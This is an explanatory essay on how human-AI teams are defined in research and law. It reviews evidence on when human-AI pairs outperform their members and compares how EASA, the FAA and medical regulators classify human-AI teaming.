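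These definitions make almost any tool a teammate if the goal is narrow enough. Neither a soldier nor a rifle can hit a target at 300 metres alone, yet the National Academies committee used the soldier's gun as an example of something that is not a team member. Madni and Madni's restriction to cyber-physical elements would exclude an ordinary rifle, but not a computer-controlled lathe, which most people would also call a tool. Only the word "collaboratively" in their definition could exclude the lathe, and it describes how the members work together, not what they achieve.

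### How often pairs beat their better member

Researchers have mostly tested the weaker reading, which needs no agreed standard. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI pairs did slightly worse than the better of the human or AI alone (Hedges' g = −0.23), but better than humans alone (g = 0.64). Hedges' g measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

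That average combines two opposite patterns. Pairs did better than either member alone when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

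Vaccaro and colleagues needed separate scores for the human and the machine working alone, so they excluded tasks that either one cannot do alone. Those tasks are the clearest cases of the strict reading, so the analysis does not estimate how often human-machine pairs satisfy it.

The same three researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to search for the papers and extract the data. Human-AI pairs again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results in 420 papers) and worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, from the 171 results that also included the AI alone). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to 0.20. Pairs did comparatively well where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the AI systems in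 it are presumably older than the ones people now use.

Average effects do not show how many pairs succeed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the suggestion of a real or simulated AI system, and then made a final decision. Doctor and AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven studies.

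The outcome depended on how the doctors handled disagreement with the AI. In a study of knee scans, the AI alone scored 80 per cent, better than the radiologists alone. The radiologists kept their own reading over the AI's 440 times but were right in only 202 of those cases, and the pair scored 77 per cent. In a study of colorectal lesions, the endoscopists alone scored 77 per cent, better than the AI alone. They switched to the AI's answer 1,367 times and were right to do so in 827 cases, which helped to bring the pair to 80 per cent.

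In all four studies where the pair failed, the AI was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. But they also report that doctors in each of these studies kept their original answer in more than two-thirds of disagreements with the AI, so the doctors seem more likely to have deferred too little.

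Medical trials with language models have also failed to show a reliable gain over the AI alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a system that diagnosed each case independently and then compared its assessment with theirs. The clinicians did better than with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the trial did not show that they beat the AI alone. In *RareLens* (2026), physicians improved substantially with help from a rare-disease model but did not match the model alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met their criteria, and concluded that human-AI pairs did not always outperform the AI in studies that measured it separately.

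Some studies do show clear gains from teaming. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o alone, a model now well out of date, was right 71 per cent of the time. People working with GPT-4o did better than both. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two baselines.

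Combining human and machine answers can improve results even when the two don't cooperate. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and from GPT-5-mini separately, then had software choose between them according to how confident each was. The combination scored 69.3 per cent and the model alone 68.9 per cent, a difference of about four questions out of 952. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* found larger gains from combining human and AI diagnoses on more than 2,100 case descriptions, because people and machines made different errors. If outperforming the better member were enough to make a team, Xu and colleagues' participants would have been in a team with a model they never interacted with.

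### The definition as a legal test

As a legal definition, the weaker reading leaves out some of the most worrying cases. The radiologists in the knee study would not count as part of a team, because they did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. If the law gave extra safeguards to patients of human-machine teams, the radiologists' patients would not get them, while patients of the more successful endoscopists would. The weaker reading would probably exclude many ordinary pairings for the same reason, including some of the accept-or-reject arrangements that Hughes and Habli found among their team experiments.

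Proving team status would also be expensive, because a court would need the accuracy of the human alone, the machine alone and the pair on comparable cases with known answers. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language people use about AI, recommends the same three comparisons for judging AI tools. Researchers seldom make all three. Only 9 per cent of the results in *AutoAnalysis* included the AI alone. At least until recently, engineers also had no settled method for courts to borrow. Damacharla and colleagues found no agreed set of measures for human-machine teams in 2018, and Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) told US defence evaluators in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that such teams had never undergone formal testing.

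In the hospital example, showing that the pair's 96 per cent beats the software's 92 per cent would take about 550 scans each for the pair and the software, assuming the usual 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Showing that 96 per cent exceeds the 95 per cent standard would take about 3,500 scans by the pair. Even then, the result might hold only for the scans in the test. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed an earlier experiment in which pairs had beaten their better member on three tasks. When they treated the questions as a sample from a larger set, the finding no longer held for the logical reasoning task.

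It is unclear whom to test as "the human alone". Riedl and Weidmann found that the people who do best alone are not always the ones who do best with AI, so the same software could form a team with one doctor but not with another. In the inventory experiment, the "human-only" participants already had recommendations from a conventional optimisation program. That is a sensible baseline for a business deciding whether to buy a language model, but a court might not accept that a person using such a program is working alone.

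For the same reason, the classification can change whenever either member does. Software gets updated, and people change too. Madni and Madni point out that pilots lose flying skills when automation takes over. Suppose the hospital's doctor could read 95 per cent of scans correctly when the software arrived. On the strict reading, the two were not a team, because the doctor met the standard alone. If years of reliance on the software bring the doctor down to 88 per cent, they become a team, although neither has got any better at the job.

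All this makes the definition easy to manipulate. A company that wants its product to count as part of a team can describe the goal narrowly, or test people under time pressure so they miss the standard. A company that wants to avoid the label can say the goal is simply to read the scan, which doctors did for decades without software.

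## Definitions based on shared authority and shared goals

A relationship-based definition concerns how people and machines work together, so it doesn't require measuring what each could do alone. If a doctor's skills fade or the software improves, the classification stays the same as long as the two keep working together in the same way. But researchers focus on different features of the relationship, and it is hard to show that a machine has some of them.

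### Four definitions and where they come from

Several of these definitions are quoted second-hand, and some are attributed to the wrong authors. Walker-Munro and Assaad write that many definitions express notions of "sharing authority to pursue common goals", and cite Lyons and colleagues. In the cited paper, those words describe a popular research topic. Lyons and colleagues propose their own test, which has five elements. The machine must have a high level of agency, it must communicate, and its messages must let people understand its intent. The human and the machine must also share mental models, roughly the same understanding of the task and of who does what, and their work must be interdependent. The test includes authority only as part of agency, which they define as the capability and authority to act when and how the agent "desires".

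Walker-Munro and Assaad also credit Lyons and colleagues with defining teaming as a dynamic arrangement that uses each member's strengths "in pursuit of shared goals". That wording comes from Madni and Madni, who use it to define the activity of teaming directly after giving their results-based definition of a team.

To apply the five-part test, an investigator would need records of what the machine may do without approval and of its messages, including any about what it will do next, as well as evidence that human and machine had compatible pictures of the task. Evidence of compatible pictures is the hardest to get, though researchers can measure signs of them. In one simulated drone mission that Lyons and colleagues describe, experimenters measured how often team members gave information before anyone asked for it. Teams in which software filled one of three roles did so less often than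 all-human teams, though they performed as well as human novices.

The organisational psychologist Tom O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, bases his definition on interdependence and roles. The humans and autonomous agents must depend on each other in both their activity and its outcomes, and must pursue a common goal together. People must also recognise each member as "a unique team member occupying a distinct role". The design of a task usually shows who depends on whom and who does what, but establishing recognition requires asking the people involved. O'Neill concedes that the 76 studies he and his colleagues reviewed did not always make clear whether participants saw the agent as a team member, though he thinks they probably did.

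A legal definition that requires people to recognize a machine as a teammate would be awkward to apply. If two doctors used the same scan software in the same way, but one thought of it as a junior colleague and the other as a tool, only the first could be in a team with it. The definition might also exclude most workers who use AI. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey in which about a third of workers regarded the "intelligent" technology they used as a teammate, and *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate.

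Berretta and colleagues probably confused O'Neill with Lyons and colleagues, because the five defining elements they attribute to O'Neill differ from O'Neill's own definition and exactly match the list in Lyons. They also thought O'Neill's approach emphasised what the technology can do at the expense of the team, so they wrote a longer definition. As Hughes and Habli quote it, human-AI teaming is a process between people and at least partly autonomous AI systems that act as team members, have "unique and complementary capabilities" and work interdependently toward a common goal. Their roles adapt as they work, which requires coordination and mutual communication. The definition also requires mutual sharing of intents, shared awareness of the situation, shared mental models and trust.

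This may be a good description of a team that works well, but it would be a very hard test to pass. A driver who distrusts the car's steering would not be in a team with it, even if they divided the driving exactly as another driver and car did. The condition that the AI must act as a team member is also circular. Hughes and Habli doubt that a researcher could use such wording to tell an AI teammate from an AI tool, and a judge would presumably find it no easier.

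Walker-Munro and Assaad themselves define human-machine teaming as a "bi-directional combination of human and machine capabilities" that work together with "a dynamic directedness towards an aligned goal", citing unpublished work by Assaad. In their examples, a machine communicates by displaying sensor data or the projected effect of a weapon, and a person communicates by commanding it to select, track or engage a target. A log of messages would show communication in both directions, so this is the easiest of the four definitions to apply. It is also the loosest. A driver types an address into a satellite navigation unit, which gives directions and finds a new route when the driver misses a turn. The driver and the unit are a team under this definition unless "dynamic directedness" means something more than this.

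### What it means for a machine to share a goal

In the simplest sense, a machine shares a person's goal if an engineer has given it an objective that matches what the person wants. In machine learning this objective is often a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes, and training produces a system that tends to act in ways that score well. A machine can also estimate the goal from the person's behaviour. Lyons and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning, in which software calculates which reward would explain a record of someone's decisions, on the assumption that the person was trying to maximise it. Most of these methods need a complete record and assume that the person's preferences never change, but Lyons and colleagues cite one algorithm that revises its estimate while the person is still acting.

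In a stronger sense, a machine shares a goal only if it has something at stake. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) defines a team by a "common and valued goal" and argues that autonomous systems have nothing to lose or gain, even when engineers train them with rewards, so only the people suffer if the task fails. On that view, no current machine shares a goal with anyone. Lawmakers would do better to avoid this sense, because evidence could hardly settle a dispute about what a machine values, whereas its objective and its behaviour in tests can be examined.

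Even in the simplest sense of a shared goal, whether a human and a machine share one depends on how broadly the goal is described. Hughes and Habli ask whether it should be judged for the whole team or for each task. The choice matters in a crash that Madni and Madni discuss. In October 2018, an automatic system on an Indonesian Lion Air flight received false sensor readings and forced the aircraft's nose down more than two dozen times in 11 minutes while the pilots fought to bring it up. All 189 people on board died. Engineers had presumably installed the system to keep the aircraft flying safely, so it shared that broad goal with the pilots. But their immediate goals were opposed, and Madni and Madni conclude that they were working at cross-purposes and not as a team.

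Lyons and colleagues suggest that human-machine teams take their overall aims from the organisation they belong to, and that researchers should look at the teams' more immediate goals. Looking at immediate goals would give the right answer for the Lion Air flight. For the pilot and drones, it would mean comparing what the pilot wanted from this search with what the software was optimising. A pilot who wants to be sure that a convoy contains no civilians has a slightly different goal from software that maximises the share of vehicles it labels correctly.

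### What it means for a machine to have authority

The Lion Air system also had authority, in the sense that it could move the aircraft's controls without the pilots' approval. That is enough for shared authority if the term means that both the human and the machine may make or change some decisions. Lyons and colleagues also require agency, which they reserve for machines with some power to direct their own actions. They consider a system that monitors an operator's body for signs of high workload and takes over part of the task when those signs pass a threshold. It has the authority to act at that point, but they classify it as automation because a designer or operator decided in advance when and where it would operate.

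A machine could also have the authority to refuse orders. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey in which most respondents thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that violate rules of engagement. Such a robot would overrule its operator on that one matter but otherwise obey.

Hardly anyone in this literature proposes equal authority. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the 2022 committee report, researchers generally accept that the human should be in charge of the team, for ethical and practical reasons. "Shared authority" therefore usually means that someone has divided up the decisions and can take back the machine's portion. To find out whether a pair meets the definition, an investigator would have to ask of each decision whether the machine could act without approval, whether the person could reverse the action in time,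 and whether the machine could block the person. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots could not reverse the machine's action in time, regardless of what the manuals provided.

Separating authority from leadership helps because a member can direct the work without having the power to overrule anyone. Chung, Holder and colleagues treat them as separate dimensions in *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*. They applied these and seven others, including the direction of communication, to 25 testbeds used in 68 studies.

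### A remotely supervised armed drone

Walker-Munro and Assaad test the shared-goals definition on a drone that carries missiles over a foreign country while an operator at home monitors it. The drone and the operator share the goal of finding, pursuing and attacking legitimate military targets. But Walker-Munro and Assaad think "supervision" describes the relationship better, because the operator still bears the risk that comes with launching an attack.

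They are right that a common goal is not enough, but their own definition has the same problem. The drone sends video and the operator sends commands, so communication runs in both directions, and the goal is as aligned as before. Only the terms "work together" and "dynamic" might exclude the drone, and neither term is defined.

The other definitions give mixed results. The operator relies on the drone to see, and the drone cannot fire without the operator, so the pair has the interdependence and distinct roles that O'Neill requires. The operator may not, however, think of the drone as a team member. Whether the drone has authority depends on details that the example leaves out. If it only flies a set route and points its camera where the operator tells it to, it has little or no authority. If it chooses which vehicles to follow, it shares authority with the operator over the search but not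 over the attack.

Supervision and teaming may therefore overlap. If members of a team can have unequal authority, as the National Academies committee accepts, an operator could supervise the attack and still be the drone's teammate in the search. Other writers try to separate the two. Madni and Madni hold that with teaming, people no longer have to supervise the machine at all times. A paper co-written by the software engineer Michael Vierhauser presents teaming as a far richer partnership than the usual systems, in which a person must approve the machine's actions ("in the loop") or can interrupt them ("on the loop"). But richness is a matter of degree, and lawyers for the operator and for the manufacturer would probably disagree about how rich a partnership must be to count as teaming.

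### What researchers study under the name "human-AI team"

Hughes and Habli provide the best evidence of how far these definitions match what researchers do. They searched three databases for papers from before April 2025 that used the phrase "human AI team", and found 552 records. Screening left 252 relevant papers with the phrase in the title or keywords. They then excluded 111 that never described the team and 22 about building AI systems. Of the remaining 119, 57 reported experiments, but four of those involved no AI. The other 53 papers contained 54 studies.

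Hughes then coded each study with a classification that psychologists had developed for all-human teams. It covers each member's work, such as managing, advising or choosing between set options, and how the team is organised. Hughes and Habli grouped studies into a type if they had the same result on four of these features: dependence, interchangeable roles, leadership and communication. They also recorded physical distance and how long the team would last, but left these out of the sorting because they found them hard to interpret for software.

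| Type | Studies | How members depend on each other | Interchangeable roles? | Who leads | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One acts, then the other | No | One member | AI suggests what an image shows, and a person decides |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more work as a unit | No | Several at once | A human pilot, a human photographer and an AI navigator |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | Two go back and forth | No | One member | A cooking game in which each player can do only some of the steps |
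| Paired equanimity | 4 | Two go back and forth | Yes | Both at once | One person and one AI play car football |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more work as a unit | Yes | Several at once | A quiz group with an AI member agrees on an answer |

Four of the 12 studies outside these types formed two pairs, which Hughes and Habli considered too small to present as main types.

In 15 of the 18 studies of the largest type, the AI advised the human, who made the final decision. In one of them, a person estimated the price of a house, saw the AI's estimate and then adjusted their own. Hughes and Habli say that in teams of this type, either member could technically do the whole task alone. These teams therefore fail the strict results-based definition, unless someone adds a standard of accuracy that the members can meet only together. They also fail a definition that requires shared authority,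 because the AI makes no decisions. So the most common "human-AI team" in the experimental literature is not a team under either definition. Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI in these studies is more than a tool.

They coded the roles in this type as not interchangeable, even though either member could do the task. They did so partly because the AI has information from its training that the person lacks, and partly because only the human is allowed to decide. The second reason reflects a rule set by the experimenters rather than a difference in ability, and a company could quickly change such a rule without changing the software.

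The most common two-member type meets neither definition, but some of the smaller types meet one. In the cooking game, neither player can serve a meal alone, so the pair passes the strict results-based test, but they don't share authority because the human gives the instructions. In the car football game, the person and the AI share authority, but the pair fails the results-based test because either could presumably score without the other.

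Even "shared" leadership can mean rather little in these studies. Hughes and Habli classified the football players as joint leaders because either could take control of the ball. In their coding, one member led throughout in 29 of the 54 studies, several led at once in 22, and the lead rotated in three. People managed others in 20 studies and advised in four, whereas AI systems managed in two and advised in 32.

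One person did the coding, and the search missed papers that use the phrase "human-autonomy team", a term used in much of the military research. A wider search might have found more machines with real authority, but the results would probably still have included the AI assistants. Hughes and Habli calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would no longer qualify if researchers required the AI to have unique capabilities and to be perceived as a teammate.

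### The dispute over the word "team"

Supporters of the word mostly defend it as a guide for designers. The National Academies committee argues that it draws attention to coordination, mutual support and covering for a member in difficulty, and that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. The committee's example is the search after a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. Soldiers, police, trained dogs and drones had interdependent roles, though nobody expected the dogs or drones to search as a person would. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, turns the idea into themes for engineers, including observability, predictability and directing the user's attention.

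These are sensible aims, but they don't depend on the word. MITRE drew them from more than two decades of research on how people interact with automation, and an engineer could build all of them into one of Shneiderman's "supertools". The committee quotes Shneiderman's warning that users of a supposed teammate may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed", and lists Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass among those who have made similar points. The US aviation regulator has also rejected describing AI in human terms.

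*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* adds that engineers often call any collection of people and robots a team, whether or not the members are interdependent or identify as one. It also argues that the word "team" hides an inequality, because human teammates are vulnerable to each other's failures while a machine is not vulnerable to anything. Such an imbalance is generally enough to undermine trust between partners. For example, a pilot can assume that a human wingman also wants to get home, but can rely only on a drone's design.

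Experiments show that treating a machine as a teammate changes how people behave towards it. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* describes a study by Walliser and colleagues in which participants worked with either a person or an autonomous system. The researchers told some participants to collaborate with their partner as a teammate and others to direct their partner as they would a tool. Those told to collaborate sent significantly more messages about the task, and sent them as often to the machine as to a person. But they acknowledged messages and commented on performance only when their partner was human. The researchers also told participants how to work, not just what to call their partner, so the word "teammate" alone may not explain the difference.

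A 1996 experiment by Nass and colleagues bears more directly on trust. When participants depended on a computer as a partner, they saw it as more like themselves, rated its information more highly and conformed to it more. Lyons and colleagues describe two later studies with similar results. In one, participants read about technologies with more or fewer teammate-like qualities, and felt more committed to those they perceived as interdependent, communicative and focused on the team. In the other, a robot's stated willingness to sacrifice itself led people to judge it more benevolent and honest. A manufacturer can easily write such a statement. People evidently grant this extra trust based on a description, though some of these machines may deserve it.

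There is less evidence about how the label affects blame. The studies mentioned earlier, in which people assigned more responsibility to someone whose partner was an AI, did not compare an AI called a teammate with the same AI called a tool. That comparison would be useful because advertising an AI as a teammate might shift blame towards the company, or towards the user who was supposed to be working with the AI.

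### Both families applied to the three cases

The table below applies the strict results-based definition and three relationship-based ones to the pilot, the doctor and the driver. It leaves out the long definition by Berretta and colleagues, which all three human-machine pairs would probably not meet. The driver and the car satisfy two of the relationship-based definitions more clearly than the doctor and the scan software do, even though the driver mostly supervises the car and most people would hesitate to call the two a team.

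| Case | Neither could reach the goal alone | Shared authority and a common goal | Interdependence and distinct, recognised roles | Two-way communication and an aligned goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and sensor drones | Probably: the pilot cannot search the whole area, and the drones cannot attack | Yes, over routes and labels | Yes, if the pilot sees the drones as team members | Yes |
| Doctor and scan software | Only if the required accuracy is beyond each alone but not beyond the pair | No: the doctor decides | Doubtful: the software does not depend on the doctor | Doubtful, unless the software adapts to the doctor's corrections |
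| Driver and driving assistance | No, if the goal is to get home | Yes, over steering and distance | Partly: each relies on the other, but few drivers would call the car a team member | Yes |

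## How aviation and medical regulators classify human-AI teams

Aviation and medical regulators decide what a manufacturer must prove before anyone uses its product, so they cannot wait for researchers to agree on what makes a machine a teammate. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) named a class of systems "human-AI teaming", but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats AI as a computer and rejects language that makes it sound like a colleague. Medical regulators in the United States, Canada and the UK use the phrase "human-AI team" to describe what a study should measure.

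### EASA's three levels

EASA set out its classification in Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. Level 1 is "assistance to human", Level 2 is "human-AI teaming" and Level 3 is "advanced automation". The agency based the levels on manufacturers' stated plans to start with functions that assist people and move in stages towards autonomy.

Levels 1 and 2 differ in who carries out the action. At Level 1 the software may inform or advise, but the user makes the decisions and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can perform "automatic selection and implementation of actions", and the user can oversee and override it at any time. At Level 3 the system has full authority to make and implement decisions, either while a person monitors it remotely (3A) or with no user involved (3B).

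EASA divides Level 2 into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation (2A), the system "works to help the end user accomplish his or her own goal". The user directs the system, which reports its decisions and actions. In collaboration (2B), the user and the system "work together and jointly to achieve a predefined shared goal". They share a picture of the situation and can change their strategy in real time, so they have to communicate. EASA's example is a descent in which the system manages speed with the throttle and airbrakes while the pilot manages attitude and trim.

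At both sublevels, the designer fixes the full range of tasks that the machine could perform. At 2A, the designer also decides in advance which of those tasks the machine has at any given moment, while at 2B tasks can pass between the human and the machine as the flight develops.

This second test is easier to apply because an inspector can check from the design whether tasks can pass between the pilot and the software during flight. Under the first, a manufacturer could describe software that helps a pilot land safely as either serving the pilot's goal or sharing it.

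### Whether "teaming" means all of Level 2

Some summaries of EASA's scheme reserve "teaming" for 2B. Others, such as *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024), apply it to 2A as well. Issue 02 supports the broader reading, because it calls all of Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and defines teaming as both cooperation and collaboration. In it, EASA also asks companies to state whether each user's level of teaming with the system is "none", "cooperation" or "collaboration".

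EASA has since moved away from the word "teaming" in its headings. When it released Issue 02, EASA (2024) called human-AI teaming a "groundbreaking concept". Its November 2025 proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, still paired Level 2 with "Human-AI teaming", according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, the agency released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment. In the announcement, EASA (2026) called Level 2 "human-AI cooperation and collaboration", even when describing Issue 02, and did not explain the change.

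EASA has hardly changed the test behind the name. In a paper for a conference of civil aviation chiefs in September 2026, EASA (2026) describes Level 2 as AI "performing automatic decisions or actions under human oversight". The paper also adds a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. A contract that copied EASA's test in 2024 would not look dated now, even though one that borrowed the term "human-AI teaming" would.

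EASA uses the word "team" more loosely at Level 2A than researchers do. It writes that cooperation does not imply shared awareness of the situation and that communication is not paramount, so a 2A system could easily fail the five-part test that Lyons and colleagues proposed. But EASA excludes software that only gives advice, which is what the AI did in the largest group of "human-AI team" experiments that Hughes and Habli found. If EASA's test applied outside aviation, the doctor's scan software would be at Level 1, and the motorway driver's car would probably be at 2A because it steers by itself and the driver can override it.

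An autopilot would also meet the test for 2A, but only if it used machine learning, because Issue 02 does not cover conventional software. EASA could therefore call one autopilot a team member but not another that did the same job in the same way.

### What follows from a level

EASA's levels are not yet binding. The agency describes Issue 02 as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, although it can apply them to individual certification projects. NPA 2025-07 would turn this material into detailed specifications, which EASA drafted in response to the EU's AI Act. The terms of reference for the work, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, provide for a general framework first, followed by changes to the rules on aircraft, crews, air traffic control and other domains. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would begin those changes in 2026, but it does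 not seem to have appeared. EASA's September 2026 account of its work on AI lists only the first proposal.

Under Issue 02, every applicant carries out a full "trustworthiness analysis", which covers safety, security and ethics. The depth of the remaining requirements depends on the system's level and on how dangerous a failure would be.

The applicant must show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model works on data that was not used to train it. EASA calls this "learning assurance", and it replaces part of the usual method of checking software against written requirements. The model must stay frozen after approval.

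Explanation means that the system must give people understandable, reliable information about how it produced a result, in enough detail and in time for them to use it. A pilot may need a short reason within seconds, while an accident investigator needs recorded data and a much fuller account of how the model works.

A system's EASA level matters most for human factors. An applicant has to list the users, their responsibilities and their level of teaming, and describe who does which task, including when the system is not working as expected. EASA expects Level 2 systems to be transparent and adaptive and to hold some representation of the situation. It also expects Level 2B systems to communicate.

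Aviation engineers assign software an assurance level based on the danger of a failure, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA will at first accept machine learning only at level C or below, and only at still lower levels if the model learned from unlabelled data. These limits are the same whether the system is an adviser (Level 1) or a teammate (Level 2). EASA would therefore reject, for now, a Level 1 system whose bad advice could bring down an aircraft, but could accept a Level 2 system that adjusts something minor.

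EASA leaves accountability unchanged at Levels 1 and 2. The user of a Level 2 system "consistently remains accountable for the operations", even though the system has some authority of its own. The agency expects to reconsider accountability only for Level 3.

### The FAA's objection

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, lists "Avoid Personification" among its seven guiding principles. The agency writes that AI "cannot be a copilot", although it can perform autopilot functions. It also writes that AI cannot be part of crew resource management, the methods flight crews use to communicate and divide their work. The FAA avoids writing about "trust" in AI as well.

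The FAA's main argument is that when automation takes over a person's work, responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer, who must set out what people are responsible for and what the system is required to do. Personifying the system blurs this distinction by suggesting that the AI could itself be responsible.

The FAA also worries that a pilot who thinks of software as a colleague may expect it to make human mistakes, or may try to reason with it. Software may do a person's job in normal conditions but fail in ways that no person would. The agency bases this worry on aviation's long experience with automation and does not cite experiments. The studies of labels described earlier support it more than they support the agency's worry about responsibility.

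The FAA accepts that AI may have "a degree of control authority over specific flight functions", which is close to what EASA means by Level 2. The principle also governs how the FAA writes its own requirements. It does not stop a manufacturer from selling a "digital copilot", and the agency concedes that human names for software may be good marketing.

The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It does not grade the relationship between user and machine. A manufacturer can put each version of a learned system through approval before it flies, but cannot do this for a system that changes in flight. The FAA considers that problem a matter for research. It wants its staff to apply the existing rules on automation and human factors to the interaction between people and AI, unless AI brings a risk that other automation does not.

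The agency calls the roadmap a "living document" and planned to follow it with policy papers, including some in early 2026 on particular uses of AI. No second version of the roadmap seems to have appeared.

### One cockpit assistant under both approaches

Suppose a storm closes an airliner's destination airport. An AI assistant compares other airports by weather, runway length and remaining fuel, proposes some for a diversion and can replan the route. The assistant's level under EASA's scheme depends on what happens next.

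| What the assistant does | EASA level | What this means for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the airports; the pilot chooses one and enters the route | 1B | The pilot needs reasons for the ranking in time to use them |
| Loads the route to the airport that the pilot chose, and the aircraft follows it | 2A | A division of tasks settled in advance, feedback on what the system has done, and an override |
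| Replans as the storm moves, and takes over or hands back tasks such as speed control as the pilot's workload changes | 2B | Also communication, a shared picture of the situation, and a way to reallocate tasks in flight |
| Diverts on its own authority while someone on the ground monitors it | 3A | Outside Issue 02, but within the scope of Proposed Issue 03 |

Adding an "accept" button would not bring the second version down to Level 1, because the system would still implement the pilot's decision. On a literal reading, a manufacturer could stay at Level 1 and avoid the requirements for teaming by making the pilot type in the route, but this would probably cause more typing errors.

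The FAA does not give these versions separate names. The manufacturer would have to show that the assistant performs its intended function and that the design limits the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. Engineers would set the assurance level according to the consequences of failures, such as recommending a runway too short for the aircraft. The FAA would probably settle the detailed criteria with the company in an "issue paper" for the project. Because the agency wants to gain experience with less critical functions first, the version that only ranks airports might be the easiest to approve, provided that a bad ranking could do little harm.

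Much of the evidence would be the same for both agencies. The manufacturer would freeze the model, define the conditions in which it works and test it on cases that cover them, such as small airports in winter. It would also have to show that pilots know how the assistant can fail. Both agencies accept that ordinary methods of checking software are not enough for a neural network. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement, but no particular set of a network's weights corresponds to a requirement such as "reject runways that are too short".

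EASA and the FAA differ in what the manufacturer has to prove. EASA asks for an ethics-based assessment, whereas the FAA considers bias only where it affects safety, as with a health monitor that works less well for pilots of some ethnicities. EASA expects every safety-related AI system to explain its results to users, while the FAA lists explainability as a subject for research. For the third version of the assistant, EASA would also want evidence that the pilot and the system share an understanding of the situation as tasks pass between them. The FAA might ask for similar evidence on human-factors grounds, but its roadmap contains no requirement that applies automatically once a system reaches a certain level.

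The agencies also describe responsibility differently. EASA stresses that the pilot remains accountable for the operation, while the FAA stresses that the designer is responsible for how the system performs. Both can apply to the same flight, since US operating rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and EASA approves a system only after the manufacturer has shown that it meets the requirements.

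The case is harder if the assistant hands speed control back and the pilot does not notice. EASA does not allow the pilot and the system to have the same task at the same time, and it requires systems to record data for investigators. Together, these rules should let investigators find out whether the pilot or the system had the task at any given second, which would have been difficult for the pilot and drones in the convoy case. But the recording would not show how far the assistant's ranking had influenced the pilot's choice of airport.

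The agencies have worked together despite the difference in language. According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA was in the group that helped develop NPA 2025-07, along with Boeing, Thales and Amazon. The FAA also lists common methods with foreign regulators among its aims. A company that wanted to sell the assistant in both markets would have to rewrite some of its documents and do extra work on explanation, ethics and teaming for EASA. The choice between "teammate" and "tool" would make little difference to its most demanding task, showing that a learned model is safe enough for its function.

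### Medical devices and the performance of the team

Medical regulators use the idea of a team for a narrower purpose. In October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under the seventh, developers should focus on the performance of the human-AI team, not just that of the model in isolation. The same regulators built on this principle in 2024 with further principles on what information users need. In 2025, an international forum of device regulators adopted its own version of the original ten. None of these principles are binding.

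A manufacturer can test scan software alone by running it on scans with known answers and counting the abnormalities it finds and the false alarms it raises. To test the doctor and the software together, researchers have several doctors read the same scans with and without the software's outlines. This shows whether the doctors notice more with the outlines, accept false ones, or overlook areas the software left unmarked.

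The two kinds of test can give quite different results. In the clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues reanalysed, testing the software alone would have overstated the actual accuracy for knee patients and understated it for patients with colorectal lesions.

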